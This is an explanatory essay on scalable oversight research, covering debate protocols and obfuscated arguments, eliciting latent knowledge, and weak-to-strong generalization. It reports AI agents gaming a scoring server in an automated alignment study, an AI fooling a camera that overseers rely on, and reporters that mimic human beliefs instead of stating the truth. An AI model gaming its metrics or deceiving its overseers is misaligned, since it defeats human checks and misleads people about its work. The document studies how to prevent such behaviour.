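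Judging a Go position by feel is difficult to split for a different reason, which is that the known exact method takes too many steps. A position is winning if some move leads to a position that is losing for the opponent, so each copy of Hugh could take one position and ask other copies about the positions one move later. HCH would therefore play perfect Go. But with 200 legal moves per turn, looking four moves ahead takes 200⁴, or 1.6 billion, copies, and a game can last hundreds of moves. A professional can judge the position by feel with almost none of that search, and nobody knows how to turn this feel into a manageable number of short questions.

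Christiano and colleagues note that the trained agent doesn't have to follow the decomposition and may learn to treat a problem as a whole. So *X* might develop an intuition for Go too. But its training answers still come from a person combining small pieces, and they have to be better than those *X* would give by itself.

### How a debate reaches one checkable step

Debate between two AI models could greatly shorten a buyer's search for a house. One model, Alice, names a neighbourhood, and the other, Bob, names a better one if he can. The buyer only has to compare the two. If Alice names anything but the best neighbourhood, Bob can win by naming a better one, so her best strategy is to start with the best. If Bob's suggestion has a hidden flaw, such as a road planned through the park, Alice can point it out, and Bob can reply that the council has dropped the plan. The debate continues until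 neither model predicts that another statement would change the buyer's mind.

Irving and colleagues base debate on the hypothesis that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In their example, two AIs, Alice and Bob, debate which holiday a person should choose. The full reason for an answer may be a huge tree of arguments and counterarguments. The judge hears only one branch, but Bob has every incentive to choose the branch on which Alice is wrong.

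Counting prime numbers shows how this can work. There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. Bob asks her to split the range in half and give a count for each half. Her counts have to add up to seven, so at least one is false. Bob picks a half with a false count, and they repeat the process.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
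| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

Alice now has to defend the claim that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 5. The judge did some addition and tested one number. For the primes below 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, the debate would take 40 splits and the judge would still test only one number. The judge finds out that Alice's count is wrong without learning how to count primes in a large range.

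### Interactive proofs and PSPACE

Theoretical computer scientists study exchanges like this as *interactive proofs*. A powerful but untrusted *prover* makes a claim, and a much weaker *verifier* asks questions before accepting or rejecting it. A good interactive proof has *completeness*, meaning that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted, and *soundness*, meaning that no prover has more than a small chance of getting a false claim accepted. Debate adds a second prover who argues the other side.

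To find out how far debate could extend a judge's abilities, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with an algorithm that has to finish in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If one system proposes a solution and the judge checks it, the judge can answer questions in NP, which includes sudoku-like puzzles whose completed grids are easy to check. If two systems debate for a polynomial number of turns, the judge can answer questions in PSPACE, the class of all questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe PSPACE contains far harder questions than P or NP.

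The proof relies on a known fact about PSPACE, that every yes-or-no question *q* in it has the answer "yes" exactly when

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

Here ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". In words, Alice has an opening statement *x*₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (*x*₁), she has a further statement *x*₂, and so on, until the judge rules in her favour. Alice can therefore always win this debate. If the true answer is "no", Bob can always win instead. So if both play perfectly, the judge can give the right answer just by looking at the finished debate.

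A complete game of Go is a debate about who is winning from the opening position. An amateur who knows the rules can check that each move is legal and count the score at the end. They don't have to understand why any move was good, but they have to assume that both players played perfectly, or at least very well.

Irving and colleagues present these results as analogies and do not expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. For debate to work in practice, the question must be breakable into steps, the honest debater must be able to find the step where the other side went wrong, and a person must be able to judge that step correctly. The PSPACE theorem assumes all of this, since its debaters have unlimited computing power and its judge never makes a mistake.

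### Judging a step with unfamiliar concepts

A person can sometimes judge the last step without understanding its subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice claims to have found the first mistake. The debaters agree that a certain "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Alice denies that the free functor is therefore unique. A judge who has no idea what a functor is can still see that the conclusion follows and that Alice is wrong. Alice can't then reject one of the earlier statements, because she has already claimed that this is the first mistake.

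A judge can sometimes check a step without understanding the concepts in it, because the rules of logic are the same whatever the words mean. Irving and colleagues admit that this may leave readers uneasy, since a clever debater might slip in a sentence that looks logical but isn't. They also doubt that this kind of checking works for all reasoning. People constantly use concepts that nobody knows how to formalise. A sound argument might also depend on a method of reasoning that the judge doesn't know. For example, a judge who knows nothing about probability might not see how several pieces of weak evidence can add up to a strong case. The debater would first have to convince the judge that the method was sound, which might be impossible.

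### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half contains the false count. This is easy below 16, but no real system could do it for large enough ranges. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe people debating physics problems where the honest side ran into this kind of difficulty.

They fixed several other problems with the debates. For example, a dishonest debater could say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. Their remedy, designed for AI debaters, was to save a copy of the debater when it made the statement and let the opponent question the copy, which would have no record of which part of the argument had come under attack.

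But they found no remedy for what they call *obfuscated arguments*, which are long arguments for a false conclusion in which a few steps are wrong and neither debater knows which. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false, but can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody could factor when they wrote. The honest debater uses a reliable test to show that it is the product of smaller primes. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it, so it can't be such a product. At least one of these claims is false. If the honest debater could always say which, they could use this ability to find the factors, but nobody knows a practical way to do that.

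Checking steps at random does little to help a judge find an error in a long argument. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one error, a judge who checks 50 random steps has a 5% chance of finding it, and would need to check 950 for a 95% chance. An honest argument of the same length would look almost identical to the judge, because nearly every step checked would be right in both cases.

These arguments are also easy to make. The dishonest debater picks a claim that would probably be true if their answer were right, and that has about a 50% chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue for this claim, then add more of the same kind. After 20 such claims, about ten are probably false, and together they can support almost anything, even if the debater doesn't know which ten are false.

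Length does not reliably distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones, because honest arguments can be long too. Barnes and Christiano describe honest arguments about physics that had around 30 parts before they were half finished. The honest side could win on some of these parts only if the judge was at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano consider an unreasonable demand. The honest debater could also object that nobody could know whether the opponent's steps were true. This might convince the judge in the RSA example, because people know that factoring is hard, but Barnes and Christiano saw no comparable way to tell the two kinds of argument apart in the physics debates.

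Physicists can solve the problems in these debates, so obfuscated arguments can make debate fail even when the gap is teachable. The problem would be worse if no human had the knowledge, because no expert could tell the judge afterwards that the wrong side had won. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only when an argument is small enough to search for errors or robust enough to hold despite a few.

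### Attempts to repair debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed a debate that an honest model with limited computing power can win. Its simplest form has three steps:

1. Alice writes out every step of her work, including her prediction of what a human would say wherever the work calls for human judgment.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
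3. The judge checks that step, consulting a human at most once.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up post, uses the example of reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions might be to find the relevant studies, exclude those with clear methodological flaws, and combine the rest statistically. Deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes human judgment, perhaps hundreds of times. In this protocol, Alice predicts all of these judgments, and a person makes only the one that Bob disputes.

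An obfuscated argument fails here because Alice has to write out every step in a form that a human could judge, and Bob can check them all with about as much computation as Alice used. But this requires the whole argument to be short enough to write out this way. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a model may have learned shortcuts that people can't judge, and that spelling them out could take far too long. If the version that humans can judge took the square of the model's own number of steps, a million-step calculation would grow to a trillion steps.

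One solution is to expand only the shortcut that Bob disputes, but this makes obfuscated arguments possible again, because Bob has to know which shortcut gave a wrong answer. The post considers letting Bob test whether Alice can solve the kind of problem her argument depends on. In the RSA example, Bob could multiply two large primes he chose himself and ask Alice whether the product has a factor below some number. He would know the answer, and if Alice couldn't find it, the judge would have good reason to doubt her similar claim about RSA-2048. This idea works in some cases and fails in others.

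In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed another partial solution, *prover-estimator debate*. The prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. The estimator never has to find the false subclaim. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that must all be true, and the estimator gives each a probability of 99.9%. If errors are independent, the chance that every step is true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. That is too low to establish the conclusion, even though nobody has found an error.

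The same calculation would count against an honest argument with 1,000 fragile steps. The researchers therefore assume that the argument is stable, roughly meaning that its conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. With this assumption, they can guarantee that an honest prover can win without much more computation than its opponent. The protocol thus protects well against accepting obfuscated falsehoods, but the judge may be unable to accept some truths.

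In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study how little of a debate the judge has to read. Their example is a calculation made of simple logical operations, each with two inputs. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob gives the location of one that he says is wrong. If the calculation has 2²⁰ operations, about a million, the judge reads 20 bits to find the location and three more to check the operation, 23 in all. More generally, they prove that for every question debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

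This result about the judge's workload doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, because the debaters in this model are again all-powerful. The judge is also a machine that reads bits without error. A person might find it much harder to check one step of a real argument than to read three bits.

### When the person checking makes mistakes

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for human error in a simpler setting, where one person questions one model. It uses two error rates for each round. The first, *q*, is the chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. The second, 1 − *c*, is the chance that the person makes a mistake in carrying it out. In the worst case every botched check lets the false claim through, so the chance that a false claim passes one round is at most

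*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

If *q* and *c* are the same in every round, the chance that a false claim survives *n* rounds is at most *q̄*ⁿ. Adding checks therefore makes it harder for a false claim to survive, but it also gives a true claim more chances to fail, since the person may make a mistake or the model may answer inadequately. If the model answers adequately with probability *a*, a true claim survives all *n* rounds with probability at least (*ac*)ⁿ.

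The paper's main numerical example is checking the product of two matrices (grids of numbers). A person could repeat the whole multiplication, or run a quick random test that catches a wrong answer at least half the time (*q* = 0.5). The target is to accept a wrong answer at most 5% of the time and a correct one at least 90% of the time.

| Method | Chance of accepting a false answer (at most) | Chance of accepting a true answer (at least) |
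|---|---|---|
| Repeat the whole multiplication once | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five quick tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Splitting a judgment into steps helps only if it makes each step much easier. Five quick tests meet both targets, and repeating the multiplication narrowly misses the first. But the researchers chose the human error rates to illustrate the formula and did not measure them. The quick tests meet both targets only if the person carries out each one correctly about 99% of the time, and repeating the multiplication would meet both too if it were half as mentally demanding as the researchers assumed.

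Checking requirements at random can also take far more checks than one might expect. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule satisfies 100 requirements, such as never putting a speaker in two places at once, but one requirement fails. The organiser checks requirements at random and is correct 90% of the time. Then *q* = 0.99 and *q̄* = 0.991, so it takes 332 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting the bad schedule below 5%. The organiser would almost certainly make a mistake in 332 checks, which could lead them to reject a good schedule. Going through the whole list twice would be better, because it takes 200 checks and misses the failed requirement only 1% of the time if mistakes on the two passes are independent.

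*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a 2020 experiment in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their judgments of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdicts were unreliable. Showing a judge only one step makes the task smaller, but it can also remove context the judge needs.

The same paper reports simulations in which a weaker language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers unchanged and 15% of its wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Haiku's approval was therefore a useful sign of a correct answer only on the first set. The researchers suggest that on the harder questions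 Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims and challenged only what it partly understood. These exchanges had no second debater to point out the weak step, though the judges Kenton and colleagues studied often failed to use such help.

### Learning to give the right answer

If the judge is perfect and every argument is short, the honest debater has a winning strategy, but training may not find it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that earlier theory has largely ignored this problem, even though researchers proposed debate as a way to train models. They study debaters who don't know in advance which arguments will convince the judge. The debaters see only the judge's verdicts, never the correct answers, and Lechner and colleagues count how often the proposed answer is wrong.

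In one example, two debaters face the same yes-or-no question repeatedly, and there are two possible arguments. With the good argument, the judge always rules for the true answer, but with the bad one, the judge rules for whichever answer the second debater names. The first debater starts with a random answer and argument, keeps them while winning, and tries another combination after a loss.

The first debater has a one-in-four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the bad argument. If the second debater then agrees, the judge accepts the wrong answer. Because the first debater has won, it never changes and is wrong in every later round. If the second debater always disagrees, the first debater makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average before settling on the truth.

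Earlier theory scored debaters by how many rounds they would lose in the worst case. In the worst case the second debater loses every round whatever it does, so lazily agreeing scores as well as any other strategy, even though it may seem obvious that the second debater should disagree. Lechner and colleagues propose measuring the second debater's *regret* instead, which leaves out the rounds it could not have won. This fixes the example, but they construct another in which opposing debaters can be wrong half the time even when scored by regret, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

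Errors by the judge can do more damage in debate training than wrong labels do in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers. There, *k* wrong labels eventually lead to about *k* extra mistakes. In debate, *k* errors by the judge can lead to a number of mistakes proportional to *k* × *d*, where *d* is the number of mistakes that the best learner could be forced to make with a perfect judge. In one constructed case, the judge is wrong in a third of the rounds, and the debaters can do no better than guessing.

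These examples show that it isn't enough to prove that the honest side could win, but they are worst cases with very simple judges, so they don't show that debate training usually fails. Lechner and colleagues' finding about cooperation also needs care, because it assumes that cooperating debaters want to find the true answer. Irving and colleagues made the debaters compete because two models that share a reward might agree on a lie.

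### Gaps a judge can cross without being taught

Barnes and Christiano distinguish two broad ways of knowing something: reasoning step by step, and learning patterns from data. Amplification and debate are mainly ways of checking step-by-step reasoning. They work best when the overseer lacks computing power or time, as in the prime-counting debate, where each step is easy but there are too many of them. They can also supply a missing fact if a trustworthy record settles the dispute, such as the verified quotations in experiments with human judges. In some cases they can get around a missing concept, as with the functors, if the rules for using it are explicit.

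Knowledge that comes from experience is much harder to check. Suppose a model has studied millions of medical scans and predicts that a patient will develop a disease. The true reason may be that the patient's scan contains a pattern with no name, and scans with that pattern usually came from people who later fell ill. The model could break its calculation into steps, but as with the face-recognition network, the steps wouldn't show that the pattern is a sign of disease. Barnes and Christiano think that experts are justified in being 90% confident about far more things than they could prove to a layperson in a reasonable time.

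Lechner and colleagues suspect that AI's advantage over people will come mostly from this kind of learning. Their example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. They argue that if AlphaFold seems to solve a problem that is intractable in general, this is probably because it has learned something about the proteins that occur in nature. If they are right, the PSPACE theorem is about the less important part of the gap. Still, AI's recent proofs in mathematics are a large exception, because a proof comes with its steps.

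Whether breaking a judgment into checkable steps works depends less on whether any human has the knowledge than on what form the knowledge takes. A person who knows the rules of logic could check any line of a new proof that no mathematician has read. But they could not check an experienced radiologist's hunch step by step, even though hospitals teach that skill to new radiologists every year.

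## Drawing out knowledge the overseer does not have

Knowledge learned from examples, like a radiologist's hunch, may be impossible to check step by step. But if a model has such knowledge, an overseer might be able to use it without first becoming an expert. Researchers have proposed searching for a written version that people can apply, and training the model to report what it has worked out. They have also proposed training it on imperfect labels, in the hope that it will apply what it knows instead of copying the errors in the labels.

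### A text that helps people predict

The researchers who wrote the one-minute instruction sheet for chick sexing had an expert to study. *Imitative generalization*, which Paul Christiano proposed and Beth Barnes developed with him, would have a computer search for such a sheet when there is no expert. It starts from examples with known answers, such as photographs of day-old chicks that a farmer kept until it was obvious which ones were roosters. The search looks for the text *z* that maximises

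log *P*(*z*) + Σ log *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

Here *P*(*z*) is how plausible people find the text before they see any data. *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability that people who accept the text would assign to the correct answer *y* for example *x*, and the sum runs over all the examples. Nobody could read every candidate text, so models learn to predict both kinds of human judgment. People then use the winning text to label some new examples, and a model learns to imitate them and labels the rest.

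Suppose there are 20 photographs, and the photographer happened to use a yellow lamp for the males and a white one for the females. The table gives the scores of three candidate texts, using base-2 logarithms.

| Text | Plausibility | Probability of the correct answer, per photograph | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (people guess) | 1 | 50% | 0 − 20.0 = −20.0 |
| "Males have a yellow background" | 1 in 1,024 | 95% | −10 − 1.5 = −11.5 |
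| "Males have a rounded bump" | 1 in 16 | 85% | −4 − 4.7 = −8.7 |

A network trained directly on the photographs might well learn the colour of the lamp, which predicts the labels better, and then fail on chicks photographed in daylight. The search picks the bump, because people find it a much more plausible sign of sex. But each extra photograph favours the lamp by another 0.16, so with 38 or more the search would pick the lamp instead. People's sense of what is plausible helps most when the false rule fits the data no better than the true one.

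In imitative generalization, a text scores well only if people can use it to predict the answers. If a model were instead trained to make predictions and rewarded for explanations that people find convincing, which might seem simpler, nothing would force the explanations to match how the model made its predictions.

The method assumes somebody can write the knowledge down in a form people can use. The chick-sexing sheet conveyed only part of the skill, and some skills may need a text far too long to read, though people could consult it through debate or amplification. Alternatively, *z* could be a neural network with labels that explain what its parts detect. But labeling a part that detects yellow light "rounded bump" would not change how well the network fits the data, so people would have to notice the error from the network's structure.

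If these problems can be solved, imitative generalization could draw out knowledge the overseer does not have, because the correct answers come from waiting for the chicks to grow up, not from an expert. It still needs enough examples whose answers can eventually be observed.

### A reporter that translates and one that imitates people

People may not be able to learn the answer by observation if a system can tamper with the instruments. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that runs a high-security building to protect a diamond. Its predictor takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the security camera will show. The AI then chooses the actions whose predicted footage looks best to people.

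A plan too complicated for anyone to follow might let a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing picture of it in front of the camera. The footage would look perfect, so the AI would have no reason to avoid the plan. But the predictor has to account for the tampering to predict the footage correctly. Its knowledge of the theft is *latent knowledge*, which is information a model uses internally but does not report.

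The overseer here lacks only one fact, which is whether the diamond is still in the room. They understand the question, and if the honest answer is no, they can reject the plan without knowing how the theft worked. Christiano and colleagues deliberately limit the problem to questions like this, with clear-cut answers that people understand.

An obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions. Developers could train it on simple situations where people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones. At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor has worked out about the diamond, in terms people can understand. A *human simulator* reports what a person watching the footage would believe.

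| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | "The diamond is there" | "The diamond is there" | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | "It is gone" | "It is gone" | Yes |
| A thief takes it and fools the camera | "It is gone" | "The diamond is there" | No |

The reporters differ only in the last row, and people cannot supply training examples for it. If people make mistakes in the first two rows, training would even favour the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

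Christiano and colleagues look for a better training method by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a method, and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which it would produce a bad reporter. They reject a method as soon as they find one such situation, however unusual, because they want something that will keep working as models become more capable. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method is not guaranteed to work, not that it would usually fail.

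In one of the builder's proposals, a person operates the building and tries to fool a second person who is watching. The operator knows what happened, so they can correctly label examples that the watcher would get wrong. Suppose people could think of a hundred software flaws in the camera. The operator exploits number 9, while the watcher thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates the watcher would miss the tampering, so training would penalise that reporter.

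But a reporter that imitates an extremely careful person, who checks all hundred flaws, would pass. It would still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows. The gap between the operator and the watcher is teachable, since the operator could explain the trick. Training across that gap can produce a reporter that works wherever some person has the knowledge and fails where nobody does. This challenges the analogy behind sandwiching, though only if training finds the bad reporter instead of the translator.

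### When models learn faster than people

The builder next proposes having AI help people understand more. If assistants taught people the relevant facts about transistors, an operator could stage attacks that exploit those facts and label the examples correctly. The assistants might be untrustworthy, but Christiano and colleagues set that problem aside by supposing that methods such as debate and amplification produce assistants that do science and describe the results honestly.

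Christiano and colleagues still find a counterexample. The predictor acquires its knowledge through *gradient descent*, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a network to reduce its errors. People, even with AI help, learn by proposing hypotheses, running experiments and weighing arguments. We have no particular reason to expect the two processes to produce the same knowledge for the same effort. They compare training a stronger version of AlphaFold with training a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second could plausibly take much more effort. In the extreme case, biology would advance through networks that people might understand nothing about except that they predict well.

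Christiano and colleagues want a way to draw out a system's knowledge that needs only a little more computation than building the same system without safeguards, presumably because developers might otherwise skip it. Suppose training a predictor takes 100 units of computation, and the developer will use only 10 more on oversight. If teaching people everything relevant would take 1,000 units, they will not learn it all, even though every fact is learnable.

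The counterexample is plausible for protein folding, where our ability to predict structures already far exceeds our ability to explain them, but less obviously so for other subjects. Better models are also better at assisting with research, and nobody has shown that the effort needed to explain a system's knowledge always grows faster than the effort needed to acquire it.

### When the model has no concept of a diamond

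Imitative generalization might avoid the wait for scientific discoveries, because it searches directly for whatever improves people's predictions. Christiano and colleagues consider the method highly speculative but assume, for the sake of argument, that the search works. Even then, the best description of the world it finds might leave out diamonds and thieves, a problem they call an *ontology mismatch*. An ontology is the set of things and categories someone uses to describe the world.

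A mismatch is easy to bridge if, for example, the predictor tracks what is at every point in space. A reporter can then find the diamond's coordinates and check whether they are inside the building. It is harder to bridge if a model predicts events in society using principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes or wants. Christiano and colleagues worry most about cases in which a network's calculations don't correspond to anything a person would recognise as a concept.

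An ontology mismatch could leave an overseer able to use a piece of knowledge but unable to frame the right question about it. They might follow the instructions in the best text and correctly predict every image from the camera, yet be unable to tell whether the diamond was there. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the complete program for a simulation of our universe. Discovering the program ourselves might take tens of thousands of years, but if we were given it, we might need only a few years to find which parts correspond to everyday objects. The right match might even be obvious once somebody found it. But people lack a precise account of what makes a match right, which they would need to train a reporter to find it.

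Developers could also try to favour the translator by looking at how a reporter works as well as what it answers. For example, they could penalise complicated reporters, on the theory that looking up one fact is simpler than simulating a whole person. But the translator has to become more complicated as the predictor's model of the world grows, while the simulated human stays the same, so at some size the simulator becomes the simpler of the two.

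Another idea is to reward reporters for answering from only the early stages of the predictor's computation. The translator can answer once the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond, whereas a human simulator seems to need the finished footage. The breaker's counterexample is a thief who first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, then steals it only if nobody will notice. After the rigging, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the theft is not yet certain. A reporter rewarded for answering early could stop there and report that the diamond is safe.

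Researchers can run experiments on latent knowledge by planting the knowledge themselves. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of language models to have specific knowledge that they use but do not state, then studied ways to discover it. The researchers can check the results because they know the secret. But the secret is something people can understand, so the experiment cannot show whether the same techniques would work on an idea for which people have no concept.

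### Training a strong model on weaker labels

In weak-to-strong generalization, the overseer doesn't need to understand the strong model's knowledge at all. They only supply labels, some of them wrong. Burns and colleagues tested the idea with models in both roles:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples. This was the weak supervisor.
2. They trained a large model on those labels. This was the student.
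3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to estimate the best it could do. They call this the strong ceiling.

They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, then PGR = 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6. A student that only matched its supervisor would score 0, and one that matched the ceiling would score 1. PGR doesn't measure how good the ceiling is, so in this example even a student with a perfect score would be wrong one time in five.

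A student can outperform its supervisor if it already has the concept the labels are meant to convey. Suppose the student is a large model that already distinguishes true statements from false ones, and the supervisor labels statements correctly 80% of the time, making mistakes at random. The rule "true statements get the label *true*" fits 80% of the labels. If nothing else the student has learned fits them better, it may adopt that rule, and it will then be right more often than the labels. Developers usually have to stop training early, since a large model can eventually memorise the supervisor's mistakes.

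In 2023 Burns and colleagues tested this on 22 sets of language questions, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer. When a model comparable to GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on the language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap. Adding a training term that rewarded confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were poor for predicting preferences, the task most like the ordinary training of assistants, and no method worked well in every setting. They concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably scale badly to superhuman models without further work.

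By 2026 AI systems were doing this research themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes how two human researchers spent seven days refining four promising methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Copies of Claude then worked for another five days, for a combined total of 800 hours, and reached 0.97. The supervisor was a small open model with about half a billion parameters, and the student was one with about four billion. The whole effort cost about $18,000.

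That nearly closes the gap on one chat dataset, but the agents had help that an overseer of a superhuman system would lack. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, nine copies of Claude shared a forum, and a server scored their attempts. The server needed correct answers to compute PGR. In a technical post, Anthropic describes the agents gaming the score in ways the researchers had not expected, and stresses the need for measures that agents can improve without overfitting to them. The Decoder reports that the gain disappeared when Anthropic tried the method in production.

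### The strong model must already have the concept

If weak labels only bring out what a strong model already knows, they shouldn't help a model that knows very little. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using copies of two language models saved during *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They trained 154 copies of one model and 317 of the other, each with about seven billion parameters, on labels from a one-billion-parameter supervisor that judged which answers were more helpful or harmless.

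The earliest copies did worse than their supervisor. Later copies did better than it, and performance then levelled off with some fluctuation. Yao and colleagues also measured how well a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, could pick out the concept in each copy. Copies in which the probe worked well learned more from weak labels, and for one model and task the probe's accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the copies learned.

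This is good evidence that pretraining matters, but the match with the probe is partly a result of the experiment's design. Yao and colleagues kept each copy's network fixed and trained only a linear layer on top of it, so the student could use a concept only if a weighted sum could pick it out. A student free to change its whole network might not need that. Their mathematical analysis also assumes that the weak labels have some connection to the truth. Weak-to-strong generalization could therefore draw out knowledge that no human has, but only if the model has already formed the right concept and human labels point roughly towards it.

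### Why the real problem may be harder

Burns and colleagues identify two ways in which their experiments may be easier than supervising a superhuman model. They call the first *imitation saliency*. A large model probably doesn't already represent the mistakes a particular small model will make, so it can't easily learn to copy them. But its training data includes a great deal of human writing, errors included. If people supply the labels, predicting what a person would say might fit those labels better than predicting the truth.

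Suppose the supervisor who is right 80% of the time makes errors that reflect popular myths instead of random slips. The truth still fits 80% of the labels, but "what most people believe" fits all of them. A student that learned this second rule would be a human simulator, as described in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. It would do well on tests marked by people who believe the same myths.

The other problem is *pretraining leakage*. The strong models' training text already included examples of people doing tasks like the ones in the test, and doing them well. People had the knowledge that the small model lacked and had written it down, so this was a teachable gap, though between two models rather than two people. Superhuman knowledge would not appear in the training text in the same way. A model might pick it up indirectly while learning to predict data, and Burns and colleagues suggest that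 knowledge learned this way might be harder to bring out.

No one knows how much harder this is. The lessons grandmasters learned from AlphaZero are one encouraging case, because it trained without human games and so could not have taken its knowledge of play from them. But few other kinds of work have a measure of success as clear as winning games.

### Letting the model label its own examples

If human labels might teach a model to copy human errors, one response is to leave them out. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call their method *internal coherence maximization*, or ICM. It gives a pretrained model a set of unlabelled examples and looks for labels that fit together. The score for a set of labels *D* is

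*U*(*D*) = *α* × Σ log *P*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, all other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions)

The sum measures how well the model can predict each label *yᵢ* from all the others, and *α* sets its weight. The contradictions are simple, such as marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct. Without the penalty for contradictions, the search could give every example the same label, which would make the labels very easy to predict.

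There are 16 ways to label these four claims true or false: honesty is more harmless than lying, lying is more harmless than honesty, writing correct code is more harmless than tampering with its tests, and tampering is more harmless than writing correct code. Only four of the 16 are consistent. One of these favours honesty and tampering, and another favours lying and correct code. Both score badly, because a model shown that honesty is labelled as harmless would not predict the same label for tampering. The other two are the sensible labels and their exact reverse. The sensible labels score higher because they match the meaning of "harmless" that the model has already learned.

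ICM starts with about eight random labels and adds others one at a time, correcting contradictions as it goes. It usually keeps a new label only if the score improves. Wen and colleagues then used the labels as training data or prompt examples for Llama 3 language models and compared the results with those from other labels.

| Task | Accuracy with other labels | Accuracy with ICM labels |
|---|---|---|
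| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 78.1% (correct labels) | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% (correct labels) | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 65.5% (one person's label per example) | 68.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% (correct labels) | 79.7% |

The last task is a rare test in which the model clearly outperforms people and the correct answers are still known. Five human annotators averaged 60% at inferring bloggers' gender from their posts, but the bloggers had stated their own gender, so the model's answers could be checked. This is much closer to the real problem than a test whose answers come from experts. However, five annotators are too few to show that no human could do better, and the posts come from a well-known dataset that Llama may have seen in pretraining.

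Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using ICM instead of human preference labels. Another Anthropic model scored it, on average, as highly as an assistant trained with Anthropic's own human labels. It scored higher for chat and safety and lower for maths and coding. People still had to write the instruction to prefer helpful, harmless and honest answers, and Wen and colleagues say that people would also need to check how the model interprets such instructions.

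### What unsupervised elicitation cannot bring out

ICM finds whatever concept the model most naturally connects with a task, which may not be the one the overseer wants. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this by imagining someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. When they asked a model which of two poems was better, without telling it about this preference, ICM did no better than guessing. The model surely knew which poems mentioned the sun, but nothing connected that fact to the question. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the method by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, adds that ICM does not work with long inputs, because the model has to read many labelled examples at once. The researchers had to adapt the method to train the Sonnet assistant.

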